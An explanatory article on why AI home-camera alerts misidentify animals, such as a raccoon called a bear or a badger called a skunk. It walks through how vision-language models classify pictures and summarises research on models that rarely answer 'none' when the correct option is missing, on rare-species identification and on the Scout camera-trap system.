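In March 2026, Tauf Chowdhury of Long Island, New York, was trying out Ring's AI alerts when he got one with the words "a dark-colored bear is walking on the paved area". The video showed a fat raccoon. *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?*, by Scott Calvert of the Wall Street Journal and carried in the Hindustan Times, describes this case and several like it. Vanessa Soderstrom in Florida got an alert about a brown bear in her yard from a Blink camera, a brand that Amazon owns along with Ring. The camera had filmed Soderstrom herself, sweeping up in brown sports clothes. Other users complained of alerts that mistook a dog or a fluttering flag for a bear, and a corgi for a pig.

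A Ring spokesman told Calvert that the descriptions may occasionally be imprecise and that the company uses customers' input to refine its model. One Wyze camera had repeatedly described a neighbour's brake lights as a house fire. Dave Crosby, a co-founder of Wyze, said the company's descriptions are usually accurate and improving, but that the models still have billions of unique scenarios to learn.

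Neither company publishes its training data, but Ring's surely included people and raccoons, which are common in American yards. When the software mistook them for bears, it more likely failed to recognise a familiar subject in a poor picture, so these mistakes are not evidence that a class was missing from its training data. A fat raccoon can look like a small bear if nothing nearby shows its size, and a person bending over in brown clothes has a similar outline.

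The stories also can't show how often this happens. More than 100 million Ring and Blink devices are active worldwide, but Ring didn't say how many use the AI descriptions. Even if the software were very good, false reports of bears would probably outnumber real bears in most suburbs. If one animal clip in 10,000 shows a bear, and the software mislabels one in 1,000 of the others as a bear, then 10,000 clips would produce about ten false reports and include only one real bear.

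### A badger in Britain and raccoons in Australia

The badger is a better candidate for an animal the classifier was never trained on. Digital Camera World's undated article *Ring camera's A.I. is fooled by these very normal types of wildlife* describes a Ring camera in Britain that identified a European badger as a skunk. The writer suspects that the training favoured American animals, but calls this "just a theory". He asked Ring for comment, but the article includes no reply.

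The theory fits the mistake fairly well. A European badger has a black and white striped face, and the best-known American skunk is black with white stripes. The American badger is more closely related to the European badger than the skunk is, but it is browner and looks less like a skunk. Software trained on many skunks and few European badgers might well make this mistake. But software trained on thousands of badgers might also make it if the clip was dark or the animal partly hidden. The model may also have learned about badgers from general web pictures before Ring adapted it to its cameras.

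A correct report of a badger from another Ring camera would at least show that "badger" is among the possible answers. Testing accuracy would require clear clips of many badgers and skunks, with a count of how often each was named correctly. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

The Australian case comes from a single Reddit user, whose complaints appear in Android Authority's *Gemini's camera AI thinks Aussie wildlife are people and cats are raccoons*. Gemini for Home, Google's AI service for home cameras, kept describing kangaroos and wallabies as people, and cats as raccoons, which don't live wild in Australia. The article attributes the errors to training data that wasn't international enough, and includes no reply from Google. Google had earlier used feedback from early users to improve animal detection, including telling dogs from cats at a distance, according to 9to5Google's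 *Gemini for Home camera updates improve Familiar Face, animal detection, more*.

Missing classes can't explain most of these errors, because cats and people were certainly in the training data and Gemini sometimes recognised kangaroos. A missing or rare class could explain why it sometimes called wallabies kangaroos, but that is a much smaller mistake. Google offers the descriptions in Australia, according to its *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, and the user had set the location to Australia, but the setting evidently didn't rule out animals that don't live there. A location filter like SpeciesNet's could have ruled out the raccoons.

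A wrong description can also set off other devices. Android Authority reports that people with early access can use events described in words to start home routines. One of Google's examples is a raccoon spotted in a certain area. If the routine turns on a floodlight, a cat that the software mistakes for a raccoon would also turn it on.

### Matching pictures to text

Vision-language models connect pictures with language. One kind matches pictures to short texts, using one network for pictures and another for text. Both networks turn their input into lists of numbers, and all the lists have the same length. *Neural Catalog* (2025) explains that training uses pictures with captions and makes the lists for a picture and its caption similar.

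To classify a picture, the user writes a list of labels such as "a wolf" and "a husky". The model computes the cosine similarity $s_j$ between the picture and each label, multiplies it by a fixed number, here 100, and applies a softmax:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{100 s_j}}{\sum_k e^{100 s_k}}$$

Here the text network computes each class's weights from its label when someone uses the model, so adding a label requires no new training.

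The next table uses invented similarities for a picture of a bear.

| Label | Similarity | Two labels | With "a bear" added | With "an animal" added instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a wolf | 0.20 | 73% | 0.1% | 11% |
| a husky | 0.19 | 27% | under 0.1% | 4% |
| a bear | 0.27 | | 99.9% | |
| an animal | 0.22 | | | 84% |

With only the first two labels, the difference of 0.01 becomes a logit difference of 1, which gives "a wolf" 73 per cent. The wolf and husky classifier uses the same two-class arithmetic. Adding "a bear" corrects the answer, because its logit is 7 higher than the wolf's. The picture and the model are the same in all three cases, so the user's list of labels determines the answer.

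A general label such as "an animal" could cover creatures that nobody thought of. It works in this example only because its invented similarity is higher than that of the wolf label. A real model might give a specific wrong label a higher similarity than a general correct one.

The similarities may also help to reject animals that fit none of the labels, because training constrains their overall level, unlike that of ordinary logits. Models that match pictures with captions are usually trained to pick the right caption for each picture and the right picture for each caption. A bear picture that scores too high for "a wolf" raises the loss, because it makes the model less likely to pick the real wolf for that caption. A low similarity to every label is therefore some evidence that none of them fits, though a coyote would probably still score high for "a wolf".

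BioCLIP 2, the backbone in the African and Swedish tests, is a matching model trained on 214 million biological images. *Cross-Modal Corroboration for Annotation-Free Wildlife Monitoring* (2026) describes it as strong at recognising species without extra training for each one. Researchers call this zero-shot recognition, but the training images may well have included those species. *Neural Catalog* warns that matching alone can narrow down the possible species but can't reliably separate those that look alike.

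### Writing a description

A second kind of vision-language model feeds the picture's features into a language model, which writes the answer one word or part of a word at a time. Gemini works this way, and presumably so does the software in other cameras that write whole sentences. At each step, a softmax divides the probability among many thousands of these pieces. The model can combine them into "bear", "a small animal" or "I can't tell what this is", so it doesn't have to choose a wrong animal.

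But a model that can write "I can't tell" may rarely do so. If the descriptions used in training nearly always name an animal, the model learns to name one. A company that sells detailed alerts also has a reason to prefer specific names, though none of the makers has said how it handles uncertain identifications. The best evidence on how readily such models decline to answer comes from multiple-choice tests in which every option is wrong.

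### When the right answer is missing

Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, took 820 multiple-choice questions about pictures and removed the correct option from each. A model passed only if it answered the original question correctly and declined to answer the altered one. GPT-4V, then one of the best models, got 80 per cent of the original questions right with a prompt designed for accuracy. It passed on 49 per cent of the questions without a hint, and on 56 per cent when the prompt told it to answer "none of the above" if every option was wrong. LLaVA-1.5, a smaller open model, passed on fewer than 1 per cent without a hint.

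Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) did the same with video in *When No Answer Is Correct*. They first measured accuracy on the original questions, then removed the correct answer and tested the models in three ways. They offered "None of the above" as an option in the first test, told the model it could answer "none" but still showed the wrong options in the second, and gave no hint in the third. These are some of the results for EgoSchema, a set of questions about videos filmed from the wearer's point of view.

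| Model | Original questions right | Chose "None of the above" | Answered "none" when told it could | Noticed without a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 61% | 53% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 31% | 28% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69% | 28% | 35% | under 1% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 75% | 21% | 23% | 2% |
| InternVL3 8B | 79% | 10% | 2% | 0% |

EgoSchema questions have five options, so random guessing would choose "None of the above" 20 per cent of the time. InternVL3 chose it less often than that, although it was the most accurate of the five models on the original questions. Vaze and colleagues had found that more accurate ordinary classifiers are usually also better at rejecting images from classes they weren't trained on.

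The result for Gemini 2.5 Pro is better than it looks. It failed to answer 28 per cent of the original questions correctly, and a model that can't identify the right answer is less likely to detect that it is missing from the options. The last column is also hard to interpret because the prompt asked the models to select one of the options, so a model that chose a bad one was still following instructions. All five models are older than the best systems of late 2026, which might do better.

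The models noticed missing answers less often when the wrong options were closer to the right one, which resembles the familiarity trap. In another collection, Video-MME, Qwen3-VL chose "None of the above" on 2 per cent of questions about the order of events, compared with 17 per cent across the whole collection. Wang and colleagues compared the wording of the options and found that the wrong answers to questions involving time were more similar to the removed answer.

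Showing the models more frames raised their accuracy on the original questions but made them less likely to answer "none" when the correct answer was missing. For Gemma3 12B, increasing the frames from 8 to 16 lowered the share of "none" answers in the second test from 24.5 to 18.4 per cent. Repeating the last of the 8 frames eight times lowered it only to 23.3 per cent, so most of the drop came from the extra content rather than the longer input. A longer clip of an unfamiliar animal might therefore not make a camera's description more cautious.

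The models did much better when asked to check each option step by step. On Video-MME, Qwen3-VL chose "None of the above" 48 per cent of the time, up from 17 per cent. But its accuracy on the original questions fell from 67 to 64 per cent, and its average answer grew from about 8 tokens (words or parts of words) to more than 1,000. A camera company would have to pay for that extra text with every alert.

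### Without a list of options

Home cameras don't show their models a list of wrong answers, so these tests may make the problem look worse than it is. *VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) compared questions with and without answer options. It used 1,500 unanswerable questions, such as what a mechanical horse consumes to keep running, about 300 pictures of things that don't exist. Every prompt gave examples of uncertain answers and told the model how to decline. The table shows how often the models declined questions about mixtures of animals and objects.

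| Model | Four wrong options shown | No options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 93% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 70% |
| LLaVA 7B | 3% | 97% |

Every model declined to answer much more often when the options were removed, which suggests that the list causes much of the models' tendency to give a wrong answer. This is consistent with the video study, where the models could write "none" in their own words but still saw the wrong options.

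LLaVA's 97 per cent is misleading, because it also declined 97 per cent of the 1,000 ordinary, answerable questions that Saadat and colleagues gave the models. A camera that described every animal as unknown would never mistake a raccoon for a bear, but it would be useless. The unanswerable questions were also about impossible facts. A model may decline to explain what a mechanical horse eats and still be quick to name a real animal it doesn't recognise.

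A standard "Unknown" answer doesn't solve the problem either. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) let models answer "yes", "no" or "unknown" to questions about objects in pictures, including some badly degraded pictures. Some models rarely answered "unknown", while others did so often when the picture was very poor. An "Unknown" option in a camera app could therefore work quite differently after a change of model.

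### Rare species

General models can recognise many animals, but they are much better at identifying broad groups than species. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models on 100,000 pictures from ten groups of organisms, with a limit on pictures per species so that common ones wouldn't dominate. Accuracy was 72 per cent for the phylum, a very broad group such as the animals with backbones and their closest relatives, but only 12 per cent for the scientific name. In a comparison with BioCLIP 2, a specialist model, the general models reached 27 per cent for the scientific name and BioCLIP 2 reached 54. Larger models improved mainly on the broad groups.

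A home camera has an easier job, since its owner would be happy with "a deer" or "a badger". Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues (2026) came closer to this situation in *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?*. They tested four models small enough to run on a device in the field, and the original BioCLIP, on 96 species mostly familiar from camera traps. With all 96 names listed, the best small model, Qwen3-VL 8B, identified 57 per cent of clear photographs but only 34 per cent of camera-trap pictures. BioCLIP reached 89 and 71 per cent on cropped pictures. The small models identified the species around 40 per cent of the time and the order nearly 80 per cent of the time, so a broader answer would often have been correct.

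The small models failed in different ways on two of the hardest species. They identified the mule deer correctly only 3 per cent of the time, and usually confused it with a close relative. They identified the aardvark correctly 17 per cent of the time, but their wrong answers were scattered among unrelated animals, because the aardvark has no close living relatives and so there was no obvious wrong name for it. If a program ran the model several times or on several frames, widely scattered answers might serve as a warning for the aardvark, but not for the mule deer.

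A model that answers in free text can also invent a species, which a fixed list prevents. When Zhou and colleagues asked for a scientific name without listing any, between 5.9 and 9.6 per cent of the answers were names of species that don't exist. Some had a real genus and an invented species, and in others the genus was invented too. The researchers therefore consider a list of candidates safer, although a list brings back the forced choice if the right animal is missing from it. They counted every refusal to answer as an error, so a model got no credit for declining to name an animal it couldn't identify.

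*Scout* (Rastikerdar, Guan and Ganesan, 2026) reports the results most favourable to large general models. The pictures came from 30 camera locations in the Serengeti in Tanzania, Nkhotakota in Malawi, and New Hampshire. Small classifiers learned the ten most common species in each region, and the rest served as new species. The table shows how often each system named the new species correctly.

| System | Serengeti | Nkhotakota | New Hampshire |
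|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifiers with ten labels | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 64% | 57% |
| SpeciesNet | 84% | 44% | 78% |
| BioCLIP 2 | 48% | 36% | 60% |

The zeros result from the fixed list of labels. GPT-5, a general model from 2025, named well over half of the same pictures correctly and got 85 to 87 per cent right across all species. This is strong evidence that answering in free text removes much of the limitation. SpeciesNet did better in two regions, but it had been trained on the Serengeti data and may have been trained on some of the New Hampshire pictures. GPT-5 was clearly better at Nkhotakota, where SpeciesNet had not been trained on the data but had a label for every species in the test.

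These species were new only to the small classifiers. GPT-5's training data from the web probably covered most of them, so the test can't show what it does with an animal missing from that data. GPT-5 was about 24 to 31 percentage points less accurate on these species than on the ten common ones. Rastikerdar and colleagues don't report how often it gave a wrong name and how often it gave no name.

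The *Scout* system combines a small classifier on the camera with GPT-5. The camera sends a picture to GPT-5 only if a second output of the classifier marks the animal as unfamiliar. If GPT-5 names a new species, the system downloads photographs of it, pastes the animals onto empty scenes from that camera, and retrains the classifier. Scout identified between 54 and 59 per cent of the new species correctly, close to the result for GPT-5 alone, while using 59 to 71 per cent less energy on the device.

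The second output is trained on pictures of other animals expected at the site, much like an "other" class. If it classifies an unfamiliar animal as familiar, the system doesn't send the picture to GPT-5, its most capable model, and the small classifier gives the animal one of its existing labels. In New Hampshire, the species that *Scout* discovered appeared 20 times on average, while those it missed appeared only three times. Rare species had few chances to trigger the check, so their pictures often never reached GPT-5.
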